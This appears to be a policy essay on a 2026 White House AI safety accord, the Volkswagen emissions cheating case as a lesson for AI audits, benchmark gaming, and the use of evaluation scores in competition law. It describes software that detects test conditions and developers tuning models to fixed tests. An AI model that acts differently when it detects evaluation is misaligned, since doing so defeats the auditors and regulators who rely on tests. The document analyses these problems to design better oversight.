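On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

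Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the accord's short text. Each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. The companies also accept that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

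The accord's biggest gap is that it doesn't require anyone outside the company to judge whether the company's controls are strong enough, as the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the clause, under which the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". A company with weak controls could therefore receive a clean report if those controls worked as the company intended.

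The text also leaves out most of what a commissioner would put in a contract. It does not define independence or a frontier model, and it sets no rules on the auditor's qualifications, pay or access. The audits are meant to give the public confidence, but the text does not require companies to publish them. Companies must fix problems, but the text sets no deadline and no penalty for failing to do so.

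The government's AI task force, which it calls the Super Intelligence Force, has begun to fill in some dates. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027, and set up a working group on the accord. Its first meeting discussed no new laws or rules, as Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported. It met the six signatories on 3 December, with SpaceX now representing xAI. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

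| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Finish writing the basic internal standards that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

The companies therefore have to hire auditors at least a month before they need to have any audit standards. The first audit report has no due date, and the companies will only "aim" to hold the board meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a narrow, confidential review. The working group should ask the companies to publish the terms of their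 contracts, which will be much more informative than the signing dates.

### What Volkswagen's cars revealed about official tests

Volkswagen cheated on an American emissions test in which cars followed a published sequence of speeds on rollers in a laboratory. Software in the company's diesel cars detected the test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure. On the road, the software turned the pollution controls down.

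In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted five to 20 times the limit, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to adjust them, but California's regulator tested the adjusted cars and found that they still polluted too much. In September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its 2016 models, the company admitted that it had used software to cheat emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

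Illegal software was only part of the problem. In 2016 the British government tested 37 diesel models and found no similar software in other manufacturers' cars, but the newest generation still emitted, on average, about six times the laboratory limit on the road. Carmakers had designed their cars to do well under the conditions of the official test, so the cars didn't need software to detect it.

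Since September 2017, new car models in the EU have also had to pass a test on public roads. The route can vary, but speed, temperature and altitude must stay within set ranges. Cars could at first emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, which the EU later cut to about 1.4 times. Since 2020 the Commission has also been able to test cars already on sale and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. Roadside measurements have since found much lower emissions from newer diesel cars.

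An AI regulator can copy three parts of vehicle emissions regulation: unpredictable test conditions, checks on the product after release, and the power to withhold approval until the developer explains a discrepancy. If regulators had lacked that last power, Volkswagen might have gone on blaming technical faults. Checking AI models in ordinary use will be harder than measuring a car's nitrogen oxides on the road with a sensor, because a model's most harmful answers are rare and occur in private conversations.

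### When passing the test becomes the goal

Critics of fixed tests argue from cases like this that once a score decides whether a product can go on sale, companies focus on raising the score. Keeping test items secret and replacing them regularly makes that harder, but a developer can still train for the test's format or neglect dangers the test leaves out.

The FRONTIER Act partly avoids the problem by not naming a test. Each verifier proposes its own methods, has to show how it will keep them up to date, and loses its licence if they become obsolete. However, results from two verifiers may not be comparable, and a developer can pick the verifier whose methods suit it. The official could require every verifier to run a small common set of tests, with items that change each round, and leave the rest to the verifier's judgement.

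Auditing a company against its own promises also tempts it to promise less. A developer that promises three safety tests and runs all three gets a clean report, while one that runs nine of the ten it promised has broken its framework. The bill would address this by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for every framework and review them yearly. The accord has no equivalent so far, since the companies themselves will set the standards due in January.

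### The burden on small developers

An audit takes a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. An audit costing $2 million a year would take 0.02% of annual revenue from a developer with $10 billion, but 4% from one with $50 million. Keeping test procedures secret adds to small companies' burden. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported in August that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the government's unpublished framework for testing models, which large firms had discussed with White House officials. Publishing the procedures would remove the disadvantage from secrecy at almost no cost.

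The usual reply to the cost objection is to exempt small firms. Under the FRONTIER Act, the yearly audit applies only to developers that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. For a developer just above both thresholds, a $2 million audit would be about 0.6% of yearly AI spending and 12% of yearly revenue, but a company that can raise $1 billion can probably afford it. Licensed verifiers are for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period.

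These thresholds answer the objection well but create a safety problem, because a model's danger depends on what it can do, not on its maker's income. As training gets cheaper, smaller firms will be able to build models as capable as today's best. The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them, so a growing number of capable models could go without outside review. A better design would add a cheap screening test for every new model above a certain level of general ability. Public money would pay for small developers' tests, and only models that showed a dangerous ability would need the full audit.

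## Using the results in competition policy

Rules that burden small developers more than large ones also matter to competition authorities, whose job is to protect contestability, the ease with which new or smaller firms can win customers from established ones. Test scores can help authorities decide which models compete with each other, assess mergers, track prices, help buyers switch and check sellers' claims. So far, authorities have made little use of them.

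### Which models compete

In April 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published *AI Foundation Models*, a short paper on the market for large general-purpose models. It said that OpenAI's GPT-4 was still widely regarded as a leading model, but that Google and Anthropic claimed that their models matched or beat it on several benchmarks. The CMA's longer *AI Foundation Models technical update report* (2024) cited more such claims, including Microsoft's claim that its small model Phi-2 did better on some tests than a Meta model about 26 times its size.

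The CMA attributed these claims to the firms and used them only as background. It identified three risks: control of inputs such as computing power, powerful firms' hold over existing markets, and partnerships between major players. No benchmark measures any of these. Even so, its evidence that rivals had caught up with GPT-4 came largely from the rivals' own announcements, in which each firm chooses which scores to report.

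To define a market formally, authorities usually ask whether a single seller of a group of products could profitably raise their price by 5–10%. Suppose a developer charges $10 per million tokens, which cost $4 to serve. Raising the price to $11 increases the profit per million tokens from $6 to $7, so the increase is profitable unless the developer loses more than a seventh of its sales. If it would lose more than that to other models, those models belong in the same market. Evaluation scores can help identify which models customers might switch to, but they don't measure how many customers would switch, so a list of similar models is not enough to define a market.

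*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates how customers respond to price, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one interface. To hold quality constant, the paper compares companies that host the same open-weight model. It finds that a 1% higher price was associated with about 1.1% less use.

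An authority that relied on short-run price data would define markets far too narrowly. The estimate from day-to-day price changes implies that a host that raised its price by 10% would lose about 10% of its sales, so the increase would be profitable at almost any margin. Taken literally, this would make every host of an identical model a separate market, which is absurd. Many customers need longer than a day to switch hosts, so the estimate misses their response.

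### Whether scores predict what customers choose

If customers reliably chose the models with the best scores for the price, an authority could use public scores instead of sales records, which are harder to get. Most of the public evidence on whether they do comes from OpenRouter.

In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied 249 models on OpenRouter between January and April 2025. Customers used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Claude cost more ($3 versus $1.25 per million input tokens) and scored lower on a coding benchmark (60.4% versus 72.9%). The comparison is not quite fair to Gemini, which had been out for less than three weeks when the data ended. OpenRouter at first offered only a free version of Gemini with usage limits, so some customers may have wanted to use it more than they could.

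*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study by researchers at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, covered more than 100 trillion tokens. Across models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 13 times as much per token as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash but was used about 1.5 times as much.

Aubakirova and colleagues' data support the claim that price alone explains little about which models people use. They also conclude that demand responds little to price, but their comparison can't show this because better models tend to cost more. If a developer improves a model and doubles its price, use may stay the same even though every customer cares about price. Demirer and colleagues' smaller study avoids this problem by comparing identical models, and it finds a much stronger response to price.

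Demirer and colleagues also compared models' usage with their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, using scores for models that accounted for 87% of tokens. In December 2025, the best available model scored above 0.7 on their scale, but about 90% of tokens went to models that scored 0.6 or less. The average score was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. Most customers evidently wanted a model that was good enough for their task rather than the best one available.

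Open-weight models cost almost 90% less than closed models with equal scores, but still accounted for a minority of use. The paper's introduction puts their share consistently below 30%, while a later section has it reaching 45% in August 2025. Either way, customers were paying for something the index leaves out, such as reliability, privacy, support or a familiar brand.

The most recent of these studies, *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026), matched OpenRouter data with Arena scores. Models within 150 points of Arena's leader received 70% of the tokens. This is weaker evidence that scores predict use than it may seem, because 150 points is a wide band. A model that far behind loses about 70% of its battles with the leader, so the band includes plainly weaker models as well as close rivals. If about 70% of the models on offer were also in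 the band, their share of tokens would not show that scores predict use.

Raman and colleagues found that the score gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. Use also became less concentrated. On OpenRouter, the effective number of developers rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. This measure is four if four developers have equal shares and lower if one of them dominates. The two trends fit the idea that closer scores give customers more real alternatives, but the researchers say their data can't show that one caused the other. Private testing of many variants can also inflate Arena scores.

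OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers and young companies. Its data leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly and large firms that buy from a developer under contract. Demirer and colleagues therefore added data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, where more than half of firms used a single model in a given month. Most of those that used several gave one model over 90% of their business. At the time, most of the closed models Azure offered were OpenAI's. Three of the study's four authors worked for Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell access to models.

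Evaluation scores are reasonable for listing possible alternatives, but they poorly predict which one a customer will choose. For that prediction, an authority with the legal power to demand sales records, contracts and lost bids should use those instead.

### How close two merging firms are

When two developers want to merge, the authority needs to know how many of the customers who would leave one firm would go to the other. Before the merger, the first firm loses those sales if it raises its price. Afterwards, it keeps the profit on them. One common measure of the resulting temptation to raise prices is:

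pressure = share of A's lost customers who go to B × B's profit margin × (B's price ÷ A's price)

Suppose the two firms charge the same price and B's margin is 60%. If 40% of A's lost customers would choose B, the upward pricing pressure is 24%. If only 10% would, it is 6%. An authority that assumed 40% because the two models had similar leaderboard scores, when the true share was 10%, would overstate the pressure fourfold.

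The launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows how wrong that assumption can be. In both Fradkin's data and the later study with Demirer, use of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell sharply as customers moved to its successor, while use of leading rivals barely changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly without visibly taking customers from anyone. These simple before-and-after comparisons show where a new model's customers came from, but not where they would go if its price rose. A long outage would be more informative because customers have to go elsewhere, but it would mostly reveal the choices of those who already had a second supplier set up.

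Scores on particular skills may be more useful than an overall rank. Raman and colleagues removed each developer's general strength from its Arena scores to see what it was relatively good at. Google and Meta were both relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations and weaker in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI and Anthropic were in a different group. A merger within a group might remove a closer rival than the overall ranking suggests. But across all pairs of developers, the similarities were close to what random reshuffling would produce. An authority should therefore treat such a pattern as a reason to question customers rather than as a finding.

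No authority appears to have decided an AI merger on the basis of benchmark scores. When the CMA cleared Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, a smaller AI company, in September 2024, it noted that Inflection's chatbot had a very small share of UK visits to such services and had failed to build up its user numbers. These usage figures were better evidence than a benchmark score, because a chatbot that does well in tests but attracts few users puts little competitive pressure on its rivals.

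### Tracking quality and price

The most developed official use of evaluation scores is in measuring prices. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the quality-adjusted price of language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. It also reports that the number of developers offering the best quality available at one or more price levels rose from two to eight in three years. The OECD took its measure of quality from Artificial Analysis, a commercial tester, so these official statistics depend on that company's choice of benchmarks.

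Adjusting for quality makes a large difference because developers tend to launch better models at the price of the old ones. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that from January 2025 to July 2026, prices fell by about 7% a year when measured by each model's own list price, and by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%) when measured across models of equal ability. An authority that tracked only the prices of existing models would have concluded that competition was doing very little for customers.

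The second method requires measuring how much better a new model is, not just whether it is better. If contamination adds ten points to every new model's score, the order of the new models stays the same, but progress and the fall in the price of quality both look faster than they were. Zhu tested the effect of contamination. Of the ten benchmarks that linked older and newer models on the ability scale, six showed possible signs of it. Dropping those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998.

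The measured price fall changed much more. Under the study's main method, the annual fall went from about 40% to 29%, though that difference could be due to chance. Under the two other methods, the difference was larger and unlikely to be due to chance. An authority can therefore misjudge how fast customers are gaining even when it uses a benchmark that is good enough for ranking models.

Prices per token can also fall while customers' bills rise. The OECD warns that AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do. Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task and could not establish that it had fallen, partly because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026. Counting tokens each time an evaluator tests a model would fill that gap with little extra work.

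### Helping buyers compare and switch

Buyers need the same figure. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that customers look at the cost of a successful outcome, not the cost of a token. Suppose Model A costs $1.00 a task and solves 80% of tasks, while Model B costs $0.40 and solves 50%:

cost per solved task = price per attempt ÷ share solved

Model A costs $1.25 per solved task and Model B costs $0.80. If Model A's score is inflated by ten points and it really solves 70% of tasks, its true cost is $1.43. Customers who use the inflated score to compare value would therefore underestimate Model A's cost by 18 cents per solved task.

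Some buyers should still choose Model A. The formula assumes that a failure costs nothing beyond the price of the attempt. If finding and repairing each failure costs *F*, a task costs $1.00 + 0.2*F* with Model A and $0.40 + 0.5*F* with Model B. Model A is cheaper when a failure costs more than $2, as most do in professional work. If Model A really solves only 70%, the threshold rises to $3. The inflated score therefore misleads buyers whose failures cost between $2 and $3, but a law firm that pays $200 to correct an error should choose Model A either way.

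Retrying may not help either, because Model B may fail on the same hard half of the tasks every time. A buyer who can recognise failures could send each task to Model B first, then send only the failures to Model A. If Model A solves every task that Model B does, this costs $0.90 per task and $1.13 per solved task, less than using Model A alone. Buyers who can combine suppliers like this put competitive pressure on both.

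Switching models also costs money. A company that needs 10,000 solved tasks a month would save $4,500 a month by switching from Model A to Model B. If rewriting its software and retesting the results costs $60,000, the company would need more than 13 months to recover the money, and by then both models would probably be out of date. Waiting for its current supplier's next model may be the sensible choice.

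Using OpenRouter's records, Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40% of the customers who started using Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still active with it five months later, a far higher share than among customers who started later. They think the model was the first to solve those customers' problem, and that the customers then built their systems around it. The data doesn't show whether customers stay because they are satisfied or because switching is hard, and only the second is a competition problem.

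Public comparisons can still help buyers who haven't settled on a supplier. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested the factual knowledge of 20 models and found that more expensive models tended to score higher, with price accounting for roughly half of the variation in scores. But some cheaper models outscored more expensive ones. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.340 at $0.42 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini scored 0.311 at $2.00.

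A competition authority could accredit AI comparison sites instead of running such a comparison itself. This proposal is modelled on Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, which accredits price comparison sites that follow its code of practice. A code for AI could require sites to publish the cost per solved task for several kinds of work, state the exact version and set-up tested, and clearly label any supplier that pays them.

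### Checking what sellers claim

Enforcers have already relied on test results in advertising cases. In December 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against IntelliVision, a seller of facial recognition software that advertised one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. The FTC cited NIST tests in which the company's software did not rank among the hundred best. NIST had tested all the software under the same rules and sold none of its own, so IntelliVision would have struggled to dismiss the result as a competitor's claim.

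Four months later, the FTC acted against Workado, which claimed its software could detect AI-written text with 98% accuracy. According to the FTC, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general writing, little better than tossing a coin if half the texts came from AI. The company had built the underlying model to recognise academic writing but sold it for all kinds. Ignoring construct validity usually leads to this kind of error, in which a real score on one kind of material is used to make a false claim about another.

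American advertisers must have reasonable evidence for a factual claim before they make it, and competitors can sue over false claims. "The smartest AI ever" is too vague to test, but a seller who claims that a model "solves 80% of real software tasks" should be able to produce the test items, set-up and results behind the figure. To claim that a model is "number one", the seller needs a lead too large to be due to chance.

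Consumer law cases are far easier to bring than competition cases. The enforcer has to show that a claim was misleading and would matter to buyers, but not that the seller had market power or that a rival suffered. For a single inflated score in an advertisement, consumer law is nearly always the better tool.

### When control of a benchmark breaks competition law

Competition law becomes relevant when a firm uses its influence over a test to shut out rivals. American courts dealt with this in disputes over product standards long before AI.

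*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a safety device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market, and Hydrolevel had won an important customer from it with a new design. A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the society's committee on boiler standards. He and the committee's chairman helped draft a letter asking the society about devices like Hydrolevel's. The chairman then wrote the society's reply, which suggested that the design was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff showed the reply to customers.

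The Supreme Court held the society itself liable, although it had gained nothing and its leadership had not approved the scheme. The volunteers had acted with its apparent authority, and the Court wanted standards bodies to have a strong reason to police their volunteers. An AI benchmark's governing body could face the same problem if a developer's employee on its technical committee wrote an official-looking ruling that a rival's set-up broke the rules.

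*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a packed vote on a model electrical code, which a private association wrote and many state and local governments adopted as law. Indian Head wanted the code to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel pipes, and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390.

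Allied Tube argued that it had only been trying to influence legislation, which American competition law protects. The Court disagreed, because the association was a private body whose members included firms with a financial interest in the outcome. Following the association's rules did not protect Allied Tube either. By the same reasoning, an AI developer may lobby Congress for a favourable official test, but it takes a legal risk if it fills a private benchmark consortium with paid voters.

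Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, an agreement on a standard will normally be lawful if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can use the standard on fair terms. An agreement that fails one of these conditions may still be lawful, but the firms have to be ready for an examination of its effects. A benchmark committee open only to the five largest developers would fail the first condition.

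#### Self-preferencing

Standards cases involve several firms acting through a shared body, but a single firm can also use a ranking or other service it controls to favour its own products over rivals'. This is called self-preferencing. In the *Google Shopping* case, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for placing its own price comparison service prominently in search results and demoting rival services. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

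Google lost because it discriminated in a way that departed from normal competition and could drive rivals out, in a market where its search engine was very hard to replace. The Commission had good data on this, showing that the top result on Google's first page received about 35% of all clicks and the first result on the second page about 1%. The court did not say that dominant firms must always treat rivals' products like their own.

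An AI leaderboard has nothing like that evidence behind it. To win a similar case, an authority would have to prove four things:

- Power. Either rivals made an agreement, or a dominant firm acted alone. Cognition owns a benchmark and sells coding agents, but owning a benchmark does not make a firm dominant.
- Conduct outside normal competition, such as secret rules for one developer or a test set-up that its owner knows will break a rival's model. Building a better product and publishing an honest score for it isn't enough.
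- Actual or likely harm to competition. The authority would recalculate the ranking without the advantage, then show that the difference was large enough to cost rivals customers they needed.
- No adequate justification. A leaderboard could argue that it shows the best models more often to please its users, and the authority would have to show that a less harmful method would have worked as well.

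Harm would be the hardest to prove, because customers often ignore scores. Ten extra points on Arena barely change how often a model wins, and few buyers would notice. First place might still bring headlines and investment that tenth place does not. An authority could look for sudden corrections to a leaderboard and check whether customers then switched models. LMArena's separate ranking of the public version of Llama 4 was one such correction, although any customers who left may have done so because they tried the model and disliked it.

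No competition authority appears to have publicly accused a firm of abusing its control of an AI leaderboard. The EU's Digital Markets Act bans self-preferencing by the largest platforms without requiring proof of harm in each case. The ban covers rankings in services such as search engines, app stores and virtual assistants, so it probably wouldn't apply to a stand-alone leaderboard. It might apply to a virtual assistant that recommended its owner's AI model over better ones.

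### Remedies

An authority that finds a problem should start by requiring disclosure, which is easy to implement and reverse. The leaderboard would publish how many private versions each developer tested, every score those versions received and any special terms. Developers would object that this reveals unreleased products to rivals. The leaderboard could address most of this concern by publishing the private scores only when the developer releases a model from the same series, or after six months if it releases none.

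Equal access would require a leaderboard to offer every developer the same number of private trials, the same share of user data and the same technical help. This may still favour large firms, since a developer that can afford only one model has no use for extra trials. A low cap on private trials works better because it reduces this advantage and also limits how much a firm can gain from luck by publishing the best of many scores.

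The most drastic remedy is to separate ownership, so that no firm with a model in the ranking controls the test. This removes the motive and means for favouritism, but it can also remove the money and expertise a benchmark needs to keep running. For a small company like Cognition, a forced sale would be disproportionate without evidence of harm. Letting an outside auditor inspect the private tasks would address most of the concern.

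When a developer tries to buy an evaluator, competition authorities can often block the merger or set conditions before any damage occurs. They should ask what the evaluator knows about rivals' unreleased models and whether the buyer could bias the results. A promise to keep the two businesses' staff and data apart is hard to monitor, so blocking the deal may be simpler if other buyers exist.

### When a shared test harms competition

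A fair test can also keep firms out of a market. Suppose a government buys only models that score above 0.4 on a general index like the one Demirer and colleagues used. In their data, the models people used for translation scored 0.32 on average. The rule would exclude many of the models that customers had chosen for that task, and a new firm with an excellent translation model would have to spend money training it in unrelated subjects such as chemistry to qualify. Buyers should set minimum scores only for the work they need done, and accept equivalent evidence from developers whose models the main leaderboard has not tested.

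A dominant test can also lead every firm to build the same product. In Raman and colleagues' formal model, developers divide their investment among skills to win as many comparisons as possible. They end up with identical products if they are all equally good at improving each skill, but their products can stay different, even under a shared test, if each developer has an advantage in a different skill.

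Real developers have converged only partly. A 10-point larger gap to the best rival in a skill was associated with 4.8 points more improvement in that skill in a developer's next releases. But in 29 of 104 combinations of developer and skill, the developer was either above its expected score in every quarter or below it in every quarter. Cohere, for example, kept an advantage in creative writing. Whoever sets a leaderboard's weights influences what the industry builds, so an authority has reason to prefer several tests with different weights.

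Publishing prices next to scores could also lead firms to charge more. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual concrete makers actually charged, hoping to help buyers bargain. Average prices rose by 15–20% within a year. Economists who studied the case concluded that the figures had probably helped the firms see and match one another's prices.

AI companies already publish their list prices, so a leaderboard that repeats them adds little risk of collusion. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, closed models' prices changed in only 0.9% of weeks, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models. Such stable prices would make any collusive agreement easier to police, though they are not evidence of one. A public comparison should therefore leave out the private discounts that large customers negotiate, because firms usually undercut one another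 through secret discounts.

Meetings to design a test give rival companies a more direct way to share commercial plans. Their engineers need to discuss test items, scoring and security, and could easily drift into release dates, planned prices or which customers each firm is pursuing. European law treats an exchange of future pricing plans between competitors as a serious violation, even if no one proves that prices rose. The organisers should publish the agenda and minutes, have a competition lawyer attend, and let an independent evaluator collect confidential data directly from each firm.

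Joint decisions about how to use the results need the most care. Developers can agree on a common test for dangerous abilities with little legal risk if the process is open. If they also agree not to release any model that scores above a certain level, they limit what customers can buy, even if their reasons are good. A public regulator can set that limit after hearing from firms outside the group, so that developers do not need to agree on it among themselves.
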